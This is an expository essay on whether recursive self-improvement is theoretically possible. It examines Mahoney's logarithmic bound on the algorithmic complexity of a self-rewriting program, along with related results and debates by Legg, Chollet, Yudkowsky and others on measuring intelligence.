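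Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a new game. GD is 0.6 and priors are 0.1 for both, but the first learner needed experience of 0.2 and the second needed 0.5. The fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 for the first and 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1 for the second, so the first learner is twice as intelligent on this task, although both play equally well.

Deep Blue would do badly on this measure too, because its designers built in its skill at chess. Self-improvement can also have the unexpected effect of lowering the score. Suppose that a program writes everything it has learned into its successor. The successor starts with the solutions to the old tasks, so its generalisation difficulty on them is close to zero, and so is its score. Most users would prefer the successor because its practical ability has increased, even though its measured intelligence has fallen.

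The two definitions also differ in scope. Legg and Hutter want one scale for every possible agent. Chollet thinks this is a mistake, because any measure needs a set of tasks, and people can meaningfully assess only the set that matters to them. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. His weights ω are openly subjective, so the user states a preference, which avoids the problem of the reference machine.

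Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the "one true" definition, and his critics mostly agree that it isn't. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet's practical test, the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, is meant to be easy for people and hard to pass by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude at those puzzles rather than intelligence.

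A theorem about RSI might do better to apply the idea of efficiency to improvement itself, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) does. In that paper, a "recursive gain" occurs when a system helps build its successor, and the successor then needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or achieves more on the same budget. To count as RSI, these gains must continue from each system to the next. This measure is much closer to what "getting better at getting better" means than a score on puzzles or games is. But it needs a way to tell when two improvements are comparable, and for a system with many abilities that again means choosing weights.

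### Rice's theorem and No Free Lunch

Two well-known results seem to show that a self-improver could not use any of these measures, because it could never test its own successors. One is Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Yampolskiy cites the theorem for the broader claim that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for any non-trivial property, "such as being very intelligent".

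Chess is a simple example of why. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it plays strong chess. For any program H, we could write a new program that first runs H to the end and then plays like a strong chess engine. The new program plays strong chess if H finishes, and never makes a move if H runs forever. The algorithm's answer would therefore reveal whether H finishes, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

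This doesn't prevent anyone from testing a particular program, or a large class of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a tester that can sometimes answer "don't know". Practical tests have time limits, so one can find the result by running the program. For example, checking whether a program gets 800 out of 1,000 chess positions right, with a minute for each, takes less than 17 hours. Its performance on other positions then has to be estimated statistically.

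A self-improver also doesn't face arbitrary programs, since it can limit itself to successors it knows how to check. Yampolskiy concedes that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. The theorem does imply that a self-improver with no time limit can't have a perfect test for all possible successors. If it never accepts a bad one, it will have to pass over some good ones.

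In their No Free Lunch theorems, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if each of four boxes holds either a coin or nothing, and all sixteen arrangements are equally likely, the next box holds a coin half the time, whatever the opened boxes held. No order of opening the boxes is therefore better than another. If coins tend to lie in neighbouring boxes, however, it is better to open the box beside a find.

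Yampolskiy writes that these theorems mean a universal search over possible minds "will not be computationally possible", because we have no information to narrow it down. But the theorems assume that every problem is equally likely, and they don't show that any particular search is infeasible. Bruce Edmonds used them to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that their weights aren't uniform. Chollet, who disagrees with Legg and Hutter about universal intelligence, also says that a uniform distribution doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He concludes only that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. Changing the weights reversed the ranking in the chess and poker example, and with uniform weights over all problems, every search method ties.

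### Testing above the tester's own level

Even with the weights fixed, a self-improver has to recognise a successor more intelligent than itself. Yampolskiy calls this problem unsolved, and it was also one of Mahoney's reasons for doubt.

The problem is less serious for many tasks, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can quickly check them by multiplying. A weak chess player can run a match between two engines without understanding the moves, because deciding who won takes only the rules. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal to rate AI systems through such contests, as chess players are rated. Their own approach would test agents in simulated environments that give rewards automatically.

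A tester can also build questions from answers. Someone who generates a sequence from a rule knows the next letter without having to discover the rule. The C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles by José Hernández-Orallo, grades each puzzle by a computable variant of algorithmic complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d.

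These methods have limits. A test can run out of room at the top: computers have solved checkers completely, so no future system can play it better than perfectly. Pairwise ratings have no such ceiling until both players are perfect, but they give only relative standing. They also need a contest with a clear winner, whereas the value of an economic policy or a new scientific theory may take decades to show and remain a matter of judgement even then. For goals like these, a less intelligent tester may have little to go on except how convincing the answer seems. A self-improver that relied on automatic scores would get better at whatever the scores cover, and how far its other abilities improved would be unknown. (Experiments on self-improving systems run into the same difficulty in their choice of evaluator.)

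### What a partial measure can prove

A theorem about intelligence is limited by the measure it uses. Algorithmic complexity is exact and well suited to proofs, but a program can add a million bits to its complexity by storing the results of a million coin flips, which improves nothing except its ability to reproduce those results. Universal intelligence covers far more of what people mean by the word, but nobody can compute it, and its ranking of two agents may depend on the reference machine. A chess rating is easy to obtain but is a poor guide to how well an agent plays poker. A bound on any one of these quantities therefore doesn't by itself bound practical intelligence.

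Such a bound can still show that a system lacks some ability, even if it doesn't fully measure intelligence. A program that has to reproduce a particular table of a million coin flips without looking anything up almost certainly needs a complexity of about a million bits. If a theorem limits it to 5,000 bits, it can't reproduce the table, however intelligence is defined. Even a narrow measure can be useful if it covers an ability that RSI depends on. For example, a proof that some system could never get better at programming would matter a great deal for RSI, although programming is only one skill.

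These examples depend on a second premise, that a given level of ability requires at least a certain amount of the measured quantity. With that premise, a limit on the quantity becomes a limit on the ability. The theorem about growth doesn't contain the premise, so it has to be established separately. The premise also doesn't imply that more of the quantity brings more ability, so a program whose complexity is rising may not be getting any better. Even a very tight bound excludes almost nothing if a small amount of the quantity is enough for a great deal of ability.

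## A formal model of a self-improving program and its logarithmic bound

Mahoney's theorem limits the algorithmic complexity of a program that keeps rewriting itself. *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, which he drafted in 2008, first defines in terms of Turing machines what it means for a program to rewrite itself and get better. Yampolskiy summarises these definitions. Once they are in place, the proof takes only a few lines.

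### Goals and deadlines

Mahoney defines a goal as any function G that assigns a real number to every natural number. The natural numbers stand for outputs, because one can read any string that a program prints as a number, and G(x) is the value of the output x. If the goal is to find large primes, for example, G(x) could be x when x is prime and 0 when it isn't.

Each program P receives a time limit t as its input, and a universal Turing machine runs P for at most t steps. P(t) is the number P prints if it halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

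P has goal G at time t if extending the deadline beyond t never makes its output less valuable and at least one extension makes it more valuable. In symbols, G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every t′ > t, and G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for at least one t′ > t. If this is true at all times beyond some point, P simply has goal G. From then on, the value of its output never falls as the deadline lengthens and never reaches a maximum. For example, a program has the goal of finding large primes if it searches for primes and, just before the deadline, prints the largest one it has found.

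This is a very weak definition of a goal. P doesn't have to represent G or be able to compute it, so a program that just prints t has the goal of printing large numbers. But a program that has finished its job has no goal. If G is the share of checkers positions that a program plays correctly, a perfect player doesn't meet the definition because it can't improve. The model therefore covers only open-ended tasks, although the gains can become tiny, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which rises forever without reaching 1.

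### Improvement and self-improvement

For a program Q to improve on P with respect to a goal G, both must have goal G and Q must get a higher value than P at some deadline. Mahoney added another condition, which is hard to recover from Yampolskiy's summary because some of the logical symbols are missing. As printed, it seems to require that Q never get a higher value than P, which contradicts the previous condition. The summary also gives P and Q the shared "goal Q", which must be a misprint for G. Yampolskiy's shorter paper on the limits of self-improvement has the same misprints. The most sensible repair is to swap the two programs, so that there must be no time after which P does better at every deadline.

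Suppose that P tests whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number as a divisor, and that Q stops at the square root. Q tests far more candidates in a long run, so it finds larger primes. In a very short run Q might do worse, because checking when to stop takes a few extra steps. Under the repaired definition, Q still improves on P. Mahoney may have written a slightly different definition, but this doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof doesn't use the definition of improvement.

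An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program improves on the one before. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020), an unreviewed preprint that restates some of Mahoney's definitions, gives this one with its full quantifier, "for all i > 0", so a single version that fails to improve breaks the sequence.

The last definition requires each program in the sequence to print the next. Mahoney allows −1 as an input, which makes a program print another program instead of an answer. P₁ is an RSI program with respect to G if the sequence is improving and Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

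A run on −1 has no time limit, so a version can take any finite time to write its successor, and n counts versions rather than hours. Each version receives only −1 when it writes the next one, so P₁ determines the rest of the sequence. Mahoney's programs are therefore closed systems, as he had asked for in his June 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list.

However, the definition does not require later versions to be better at writing successors. A sequence qualifies if each version is better than the last at the goal, even if the method of improvement never changes. Mahoney's term "RSI program" is therefore broader than the usual sense of RSI, and includes ordinary self-improvement that never stops.

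### A program that counts

The simplest program that meets the definition just counts. Let larger outputs be better, so that G(x) = x. Version i contains a counter with the value i. Given a deadline t, it prints t + i. Given −1, it prints a copy of itself with the counter set to i + 1.

The standard way for a program to print its own text is to store part of that text as data and use the data twice, once as instructions and once as a quotation. A sentence can do the same: Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:" Following the instruction reproduces the whole sentence. The counting program copies itself this way, adding one to the counter as it does.

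Every version has the goal, because a longer deadline leads to a larger number. At any deadline long enough for both to finish, version i + 1 prints a number one larger than version i does, so each version improves on the last. If 1,000 steps is long enough, then at that deadline version 1 prints 1,001 and version 1,000,000 prints 1,001,000. Version 1 is therefore an RSI program.

This program isn't intelligent in any ordinary sense, and it doesn't get better at improving itself, because every rewrite uses the same routine to add one to the number it prints. Although the versions improve forever, a one-line program that prints 2t beats version n at every deadline t longer than n, because 2t is then larger than t + n.

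When Mahoney announced the draft on the SL4 list on 14 September 2008, he called the self-improving program he had written to go with it "rather trivial" (quoted in Denis 2008, *A model of RSI*). The counting program is still enough to prove that RSI programs, as he defines them, exist, but it also shows that meeting his definition is not evidence of intelligence.

Mahoney raised a similar objection to a definition Rene de Visser proposed on 10 September, which measured a system by how much output it produces for the resources it uses and by how quickly that ratio rises. Mahoney replied that a program that prints the word "paperclip" forever would then count as intelligent, since it produces a lot of text with few resources. The same objection applies to his own definition, because G can be any function, including one that gives high scores to outputs nobody wants.

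### The proof

The theorem is that the algorithmic complexity of Pₙ is O(log n). The idea behind the proof is that one can print Pₙ without having stored it, by starting from P₁ and repeating the rewrites:

1. Take P₁ as the current program.
2. Run the current program on −1, and make whatever it prints the new current program.
3. After n − 1 rounds of step 2, print the current program.

These instructions are themselves a program that prints Pₙ, so the complexity of Pₙ can't exceed their length. They contain a description of P₁, which takes K(P₁) bits if it is as short as possible. They also contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the loop, which takes some fixed number of bits c. So, approximately,

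K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c.

K(P₁) and c are the same for every n, so only the logarithm grows. (Depending on the machine, the program may need a few more bits to mark where the number n ends. One common method takes 12 extra bits when n is a million and 20 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, so the result is still O(log n).)

The logarithmic term is about 20 bits after a million rewrites, 30 bits after a billion, and 332 bits after 10¹⁰⁰. If P₁ has a complexity of 5,000 bits and the loop takes 200 bits, the program's complexity after a billion rewrites is at most about 5,230 bits. A program that had rewritten itself once a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10¹⁷ rewrites, and the logarithmic term would be about 59 bits, less than eight characters of plain text.

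The proof does not require the programs to get better. Step 2 works for any program that prints another program, so the same bound would hold for a sequence in which every version was worse than the last. The goal, the deadlines and the comparison between versions determine which sequences count as self-improvement, but the derivation of the logarithm does not use them.

The proof depends on each version being exactly determined by the one before. Suppose instead that every version flipped a coin and added the result to its successor's code. Repeating the rewrites would produce different flips, so the instructions for printing Pₙ would have to include a record of the original ones. After a million rewrites, that record would almost certainly add about a million bits. Data from outside would have the same effect, unless a short program could generate it.

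### Whether a program can print a more complex one

A Turing machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Mahoney claimed in June 2008 that this was impossible, and people still repeat his mistake.

Peter de Blanc refuted it a week later in the thread Mahoney had started. He imagined a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one, which is essentially the counting program. Its descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them. Let K be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of K or less, because only finitely many programs are that short, so some descendant must have a complexity above K. Let machine N be the first such descendant. Machine N − 1 has a complexity of at most K, but it prints machine N, which is more complex.

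If K is 1,000 bits, for example, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ machines have a complexity of 1,000 bits or less, so the complexity must have risen above 1,000 bits by the time the model number reaches 2¹⁰⁰¹. This holds even though we can't tell from the argument which machine first exceeds 1,000 bits.

The claim leaves out the length of the instructions needed to get from the shortest description of Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁. These instructions unpack Pᵢ, run it on −1 and print the result. The correct statement is that K(Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ K(Pᵢ) + c, where c is the length of the instructions and is the same at every step. One step can therefore increase complexity, but by at most c.

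Adding up these constants gives a much weaker bound than Mahoney's. If c were 100 bits, the sum over a million steps would allow up to 100 million bits. Mahoney's bound allows only about 20 bits plus a constant, because the instructions for one step need to appear only once, in a loop, along with the number of repetitions.

De Blanc's way of counting machines also shows that Mahoney's bound is close to the best possible. There are fewer than n/2 programs shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits, so more than half of the first n versions of the counting program must have a complexity of at least log₂ n − 1. However, complexity can fall even as the output grows. A typical 100-digit counter takes about 332 bits to specify, but the larger number 10¹⁰⁰ has a much shorter description ("one followed by a hundred zeros").

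The false claim that no program can print a more complex one conflicts with the logarithmic bound. If the claim were true, the complexity of Pₙ could never exceed that of P₁, and the theorem would have no logarithm. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's bound and, about a page later, repeats the claim as a further argument against RSI without noting the conflict.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the possibility of self-improvement in *Complexity and Intelligence*, but he accepts a strong form of the claim: without a source of true randomness, "no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity". His example is a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner after a predefined number of generations. He argues that the winner is no more complex than the program. This is correct to within a constant, but only because the program already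 contains the number of generations. If the simulation runs indefinitely and somebody picks the winner of generation n, a description of that winner may have to include n.

The logarithm in Mahoney's theorem comes from having to specify a version's position in the sequence. A program of fixed length can print the whole endless sequence of versions, but printing only the nth also requires n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about the universe. He suggests that a program containing only the laws of physics might be able to print all of it, but would also need the Earth's location to print the Earth alone. His claim is true of a closed system's entire history but not of its successive states.

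*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* repeats the mistake in its reply to a Twitter user. He argued that self-improvement is impossible because a program would have to produce a successor more complex than itself, which he considered a contradiction. The post disputes his assumption that a better program must be more complex, but it accepts that the successor can't be more complex. A reader's comment correctly states that the successor's complexity can exceed the original's by at most a constant.

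### Code and data

An SL4 list member who signed only as Denis replied to Mahoney's announcement the next day. He thought that a program searching for ways to improve its behaviour, without using any other data, could be a good idea. But he called "rewriting itself" an illusion, because a program and its data are both symbols on the same tape, with no substantial difference between them. If a program that occupies C squares of tape overwrites itself, it gains only the use of those squares, and that constant soon stops mattering as the computation grows.

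His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual program for solving it keeps a list of the moves it still has to work out, and the list changes constantly. The program itself never changes, but an observer who looked only at the list might mistake it for a program that was rewriting itself.

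The same is true of the counting program. A programmer could write a single program that adds one to a variable a million times, instead of printing a million versions of the counting program. The text of that single program would not change, and it could give the same answers.

Mahoney agreed on 16 September. He wrote that under the definitions in his paper, there is no difference between RSI and "a simple program with a goal", by which he meant a program whose output would be more valuable if it had more time.

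We can see why by turning each kind of program into the other. Given an RSI program, one can write a fixed program that spends half its time generating new versions and the other half running the latest one. With a longer deadline it gets further along the sequence, so its answers will normally be better. In the other direction, an ordinary program that searches for primes can be made into an RSI program. When it receives −1, it searches for a prime larger than any it has stored, then prints a copy of itself with the new prime stored inside. At short deadlines the copy can print this prime at once, while the older version is still searching for it. At long deadlines both find larger primes by the same search and do about equally well. The copy therefore counts as an improvement even though the program has only saved its results, and the process can continue forever because there are infinitely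 many primes.

Denis's point applies to the theorem as well as to the definition. If a computer runs a fixed program and receives no input, one can reconstruct the contents of its memory after n steps from the program, the number n and a loop, so the complexity of those contents is also O(log n). Mahoney's theorem is thus a special case of a general fact about closed, deterministic computation, and the bound does not depend on self-improvement.

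### Mahoney's attempted repair

In the same message, Mahoney tried to define RSI in a way that separated it from other kinds of progress. His examples of self-improvement included books on how to write books, computer-aided design of faster computers, and the genetic engineering of people with larger brains. He wanted to exclude machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic development.

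He proposed that RSI differs in using no outside information that wasn't available at the start. The agents that carry out the improvement must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are making progress towards it. He thought that in the cases he excluded, the agents and the larger system have different goals. A teacher and a student want different things, and evolution favours competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

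Excluding outside information doesn't solve the problem Denis raised. The programs in Mahoney's model already receive nothing except a deadline or −1, so the exclusion removes none of them. It doesn't remove an ordinary search for primes either, since that also uses no outside information. The exclusion separates closed systems from open ones, and both kinds include programs that nobody would describe as self-improving.

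The requirement that agents can compute the goal and test their progress is new, since the original definitions let G be any function. But the counting program could satisfy it with one more line of code to check that i + 1 is larger than i. The search for primes already satisfies it, because it has to test whether each number is prime.

The repair also doesn't fit Mahoney's own examples very well. Engineers who design faster computers learn from measurements of the chips they build, and genetic engineers would need experiments to find out which genes lead to larger brains. Both use information that wasn't available at the start. Reddy, by contrast, describes a program that gets better at chess by playing against itself. It receives no outside information and pursues a single goal, so it seems to qualify as RSI, but most people would also call it machine learning, which Mahoney excluded.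 Shared goals don't rule out outside information, since a student who wants exactly what the teacher wants still learns from the teacher.

Stuart Armstrong had run into a similar difficulty in June, when he wrote in Mahoney's thread that "figuring out for themselves" wasn't clearly defined. Mahoney seems to have recognised that the repair was unfinished, because he ended his September message by asking how to express the idea formally as a property of Turing machines.

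On 12 October, Denis answered by describing a general problem solver that first finds the shortest program that defines a problem, then finds a program that does the same job with the time and memory available, and finally runs it. Self-improvement would mean carrying out these steps with less time and memory. He doubted that applying the solver to itself would be useful, because no computer could do the computation, and he thought the first step was the biggest obstacle. He suggested giving the solver information about the kinds of problem that really occur, which he believed were a very small part of those that mathematics allows. His proposal is only a sketch, but it defines improvement as saving time and memory, which algorithmic complexity does not measure.

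## Does a bound on complexity mean slow growth in intelligence?

Mahoney's theorem limits the complexity of a program and contains no measure of its intelligence. Anyone who wants to conclude that intelligence must grow slowly has to supply a connecting premise, which is line 2 here:

1. The algorithmic complexity of a closed self-improving program grows at most as fast as log n, where n is the number of versions.
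2. A program can be only as intelligent as its algorithmic complexity allows.
3. So the program's intelligence grows at most as fast as log n.

The theorem proves only line 1. Yampolskiy concluded directly from it that little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. Elsewhere in the same paper, he described inventing "a more capable and so a more complex system", which assumes the premise that a more capable system must be more complex.

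The premise that complexity limits intelligence also needs to be stronger. Suppose that the most intelligent program with a complexity of k bits scores 2ᵏ on some scale. This satisfies the premise, but a program that gains log₂ n bits over n rewrites could multiply its score by n. The conclusion follows only if the best possible score rises no faster than roughly in proportion to k. For some goals it rises much faster. If the goal is to print the largest possible number, for example, the best score for a k-bit program eventually outgrows every computable function of k.

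### Legg's theorem on prediction

The best support for the premise comes from the theory of prediction. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. By Legg's definition, a program can learn to predict a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. He gave the programs unlimited time, memory and data, so only their design could limit what they learned to predict.

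Legg proved that a program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, give or take a constant. (The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it digit by digit.)

The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that it always gets wrong, by computing each prediction and writing down the opposite digit. For example, if a predictor first predicts 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit of the sequence, the sequence built against it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, although the pattern is obvious. A program can print such a sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions that reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity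 or less, so one that succeeds on every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more.

Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. His predictor stores one number, the count of programs up to n bits long that print endless sequences. It runs all programs up to that length until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one that agrees with the digits seen so far.

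Mahoney's bound holds whatever the versions do, so it also covers a series of predictors that each write the next. In the earlier example, a program that started at 5,000 bits had at most about 5,230 bits after a billion rewrites. If we ignore Legg's constant, that program can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 6,000 bits. Reaching 6,000 bits would take at least 2⁸⁰⁰ rewrites, or more than 10²⁴⁰. So the argument for slow growth is sound for this ability. Legg extended his result to reward-seeking agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

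### Which sequences need a complex predictor

Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that fails on even one of these sequences doesn't meet that standard, even if nobody will ever come across the sequence. Simple predictors can still learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however many random digits come first. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn a gigabyte of random data repeated forever, a sequence with a complexity of about eight billion bits. It guesses badly during the first gigabyte and then copies from it.

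Another result in the paper narrows the theorem's reach further. Legg showed that one predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence for which some program, beyond some point, prints the nth digit within 2ⁿ steps. This limit is very generous, since a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the limit doubles with each further digit. Sequences that require a complex predictor must keep exceeding it, and Legg describes them as practically impossible to compute. If the patterns people want to predict come from processes that a computer could simulate in a reasonable time, a small predictor is enough in principle.

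That small predictor is too slow to use in practice. To guess the 101st digit, it runs every program of up to 100 bits. There are more than 10³⁰ of these, and it gives each one more than 10³⁰ steps. A self-improver that started with this predictor would need a way to make similar guesses in far less time, and algorithmic complexity doesn't measure gains in speed.

Legg's definition of learning also ignores how soon the mistakes stop. When that matters, the premise has some practical force, because stored information can save a system much learning. A weather forecaster that starts with a century of local records will make fewer early mistakes than one that starts with none, and those records add to its complexity. But the records help because they are about the weather, and extra bits of some other kind would not help.

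### Search, speed and copies

A short program can solve hard problems by searching. If a problem comes with a mechanical test, such as a proof checker, the program can go through all strings in order and print the first one that passes. It will find a proof if there is one, and it doesn't have to be any longer to find a proof of ten million symbols than to find one of ten.

Strictly speaking, a proof found this way isn't much more complex than the problem, since a fixed search program produces it from the problem. But this doesn't matter to someone who needs the proof, because a proof of ten million symbols can be extremely hard to find even if a short program would eventually print it.

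A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gave Levin search as a counterexample to the premise. Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a 50-bit program would solve a problem in one second, Levin search may need about 2⁵⁰ seconds, or 36 million years, to get the answer from it. A self-improver that found that program and ran it directly would make an enormous gain, but its complexity need hardly change.

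Ordinary programming has similar cases. A primality test that stops trying divisors at the square root differs by only a few symbols from one that tries every smaller number, but it is about a million times faster for a prime near a trillion.

Another commenter in the Anton discussion gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. If a fixed procedure generates any "random" choices made during practice, the program has almost the same algorithmic complexity after one game as after 10²⁰ games, because the same code produces both versions and only the number of games differs. But only the second version can play well without more practice.

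In a message of 20 June 2008, Mahoney imagined an agent that makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays chess against it, with only the winner surviving. He expected many rounds to produce an agent that plays chess very well. If a fixed procedure generates the modifications, his later theorem applies, and a million rounds can add only about 20 bits plus a constant to the agent's complexity. So the agent could go from playing badly to playing very well under a bound that seems to allow almost no progress.

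He objected to the scheme's test. The agents might eventually solve chess, and he thought that choosing harder problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. The second claim seems too strong, since a computer that can easily multiply two large primes may have no practical way to recover them from the product. Both objections would apply even if complexity could grow without limit.

Complexity can also rise without any gain in ability. A reader of the Anton post compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them, while the other calculates a parabola from the starting position, velocity and strength of gravity. If the data points include random measurement errors, the first program is more complex but predicts less accurately.

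Thomas McCabe (2008), replying in Mahoney's SL4 thread, estimated that the combined complexity of a billion personal computers was probably within a few orders of magnitude of that of a single PC, although together they are far more useful. If the computers are identical, describing all of them takes only about 30 bits plus a constant more than describing one, because the description only needs an added instruction to repeat it a billion times. A billion copies of a search program can check a billion times as many candidates in an hour as one copy can. That doesn't make them a billion times as intelligent, and some problems don't divide up so neatly, but a system that acquired them could do much more than before.

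### Information from outside

The bound changes when a program receives information from outside. To reproduce version n, one now needs the original program, the number n, and a record of everything the versions have taken in. If D is that record, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(D) + log₂ n + c.

The new term can be far larger than the logarithm. Suppose a system rewrites itself once a day and each day reads new text that compresses to two million bits. After a year, log₂ n is less than 9, while K(D) may be as high as 730 million bits. K(D) is only an upper limit on the complexity gained from reading, because a system that forgets what it reads, or reads only what it could have calculated, gains none.

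People also depend on information from outside. Mahoney himself estimates that a person can learn a hundred times as much information as the genes contain, so a bound for closed systems would greatly underestimate how much an adult knows. McCabe thought outside information settled the question for real machines, since the input to any real device is hugely complex.

A commenter in the Anton discussion asked whether the argument concerned the complexity of the program alone or of the program together with its data. An interpreter (a program that runs other programs), for example, has fixed complexity, but it can run a program of any complexity that it receives as data. Its fixed complexity therefore doesn't limit what the whole system can do. If we count the data as well, complexity can grow as fast as data comes in.

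Access to outside information doesn't guarantee rapid improvement, since experiments take time and useful data may be scarce. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a Bayesian model, in which a reasoning agent updates probabilities as evidence arrives, to argue that there are important limits on how far self-modification can improve the agent's predictions. If that is right, better code can't fully replace better evidence, though an agent that can gather more evidence could still improve.

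### What a closed system could know about mathematics

The strongest argument that a self-improver needs outside information concerns mathematics. It builds on Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever finishes) in every case. A program that solves it for all programs of up to N bits must have a complexity of at least about N bits. A closed system can hardly increase its complexity, so an AI might seem to need to observe the world to get better at mathematics.

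In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls this inference a non sequitur. Solving a class of problems may require at least N bits, but adding bits doesn't necessarily let a system solve more problems. He notes that adding a "bucket of random bits" would also increase a system's complexity.

He also argues that observing the world can't teach a system much mathematics that it couldn't have worked out alone. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every observation it might make within some number of steps, along with its reaction to each, without becoming more complex. If one of those observations were a brilliant proof, the system would already have generated the proof and checked it. Real observations help the system find out which possible world it is in. They would extend its mathematics only in a case like one where a light in the sky happened to flash correct answers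 to the halting problem and the system had been built to trust it.

His most striking example is a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads across the galaxies. The civilisation as a whole has a complexity of no more than about 400 bits. A single human brain has far more, because it takes many bits to single out one particular brain. But it would be absurd to conclude that the person is more capable than the civilisation. (Yudkowsky's 400 bits is a guess at how short such a program could be, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

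Yudkowsky overstated one point when he wrote that he would drop dead of shock if a 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Commenters pointed out that such a machine exists. The reason is easiest to see with programs. Of all the programs of up to N bits that halt, one runs the longest. A solver can contain that program, run it to count its steps, and then run any other program of that size for the same number of steps. A program that is still running after that will never halt. The solver needs only about N bits plus a constant.

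This is probably the best point in favour of the premise, because the right extra bits would give a system mathematical ability that no closed system could reach without them. But no general method can identify the program that takes the longest to finish. As far as anyone knows, human mathematicians can't get those bits by observing the world either, so the limit doesn't put a closed AI at a disadvantage to them.

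One weakness in Yudkowsky's argument that observation adds little to mathematics is that it assumes unlimited computing power. A commenter noted that some problems may have answers that are easy to check but take far too long to find. A system with limited computing power could then learn a great deal from a proof somebody sent it, even though it would eventually have found the same proof itself. In practice, both time and outside information matter for mathematics, and Mahoney's bound covers neither.

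### The argument with Anton

*Contra Anton* answers a Twitter user who defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world and claimed that a better predictor is necessarily more complex. His short proof starts with a predictor p₁ of complexity k₁. If a less complex program could predict the world equally well, he argued, then k₁ would not be the minimum for that level of intelligence, which is a contradiction. He concluded that a better predictor must have a complexity above k₁, and that p₁ can't produce one.

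The mistake is to overlook that k₁ is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly the same predictions as p₁, including the wrong ones. A shorter program could make different predictions that are right more often without changing k₁.

The *Contra Anton* post makes a similar point with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A fairly short program can specify such a reasoner by giving its initial probabilities and a method for approximating the calculations. A worse reasoner may need a longer program, because the program has to describe the particular ways it goes wrong. Improvement could therefore make a program less complex.

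Some commenters suggested a more charitable reading, in which p₁ is the shortest program that reaches a given accuracy. A more accurate program also reaches that accuracy, so it can't be shorter than p₁. This is Anton's best point, and it is valid. But the first version of a self-improving system is very unlikely to be the shortest program that performs as well as it does, so it should be able to improve a lot without adding bits. The repaired argument also doesn't show how many extra bits an improvement would need, and a system can add some when it rewrites itself.

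One reader cited Legg's theorem as a sign that Anton may have been at least partly right. The theorem does show that better prediction requires more complexity, but only if "better" means able to learn every sequence up to a higher level of complexity. Anton's definition was about predicting the actual world, which may not require that ability.

### What the bound rules out

The bound means that a closed, deterministic self-improver cannot rapidly raise the level of complexity up to which it can predict every sequence or solve the halting problem for every program. Yudkowsky's essay accepts a limit of this kind, using the example of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with a given number of states can take from a blank tape. He doubts that a self-improving mind without senses could ever work out the function's value for 100 states,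 but he puts the limit on such a mind's mathematical ability at about the level of a civilisation far larger than the visible universe.

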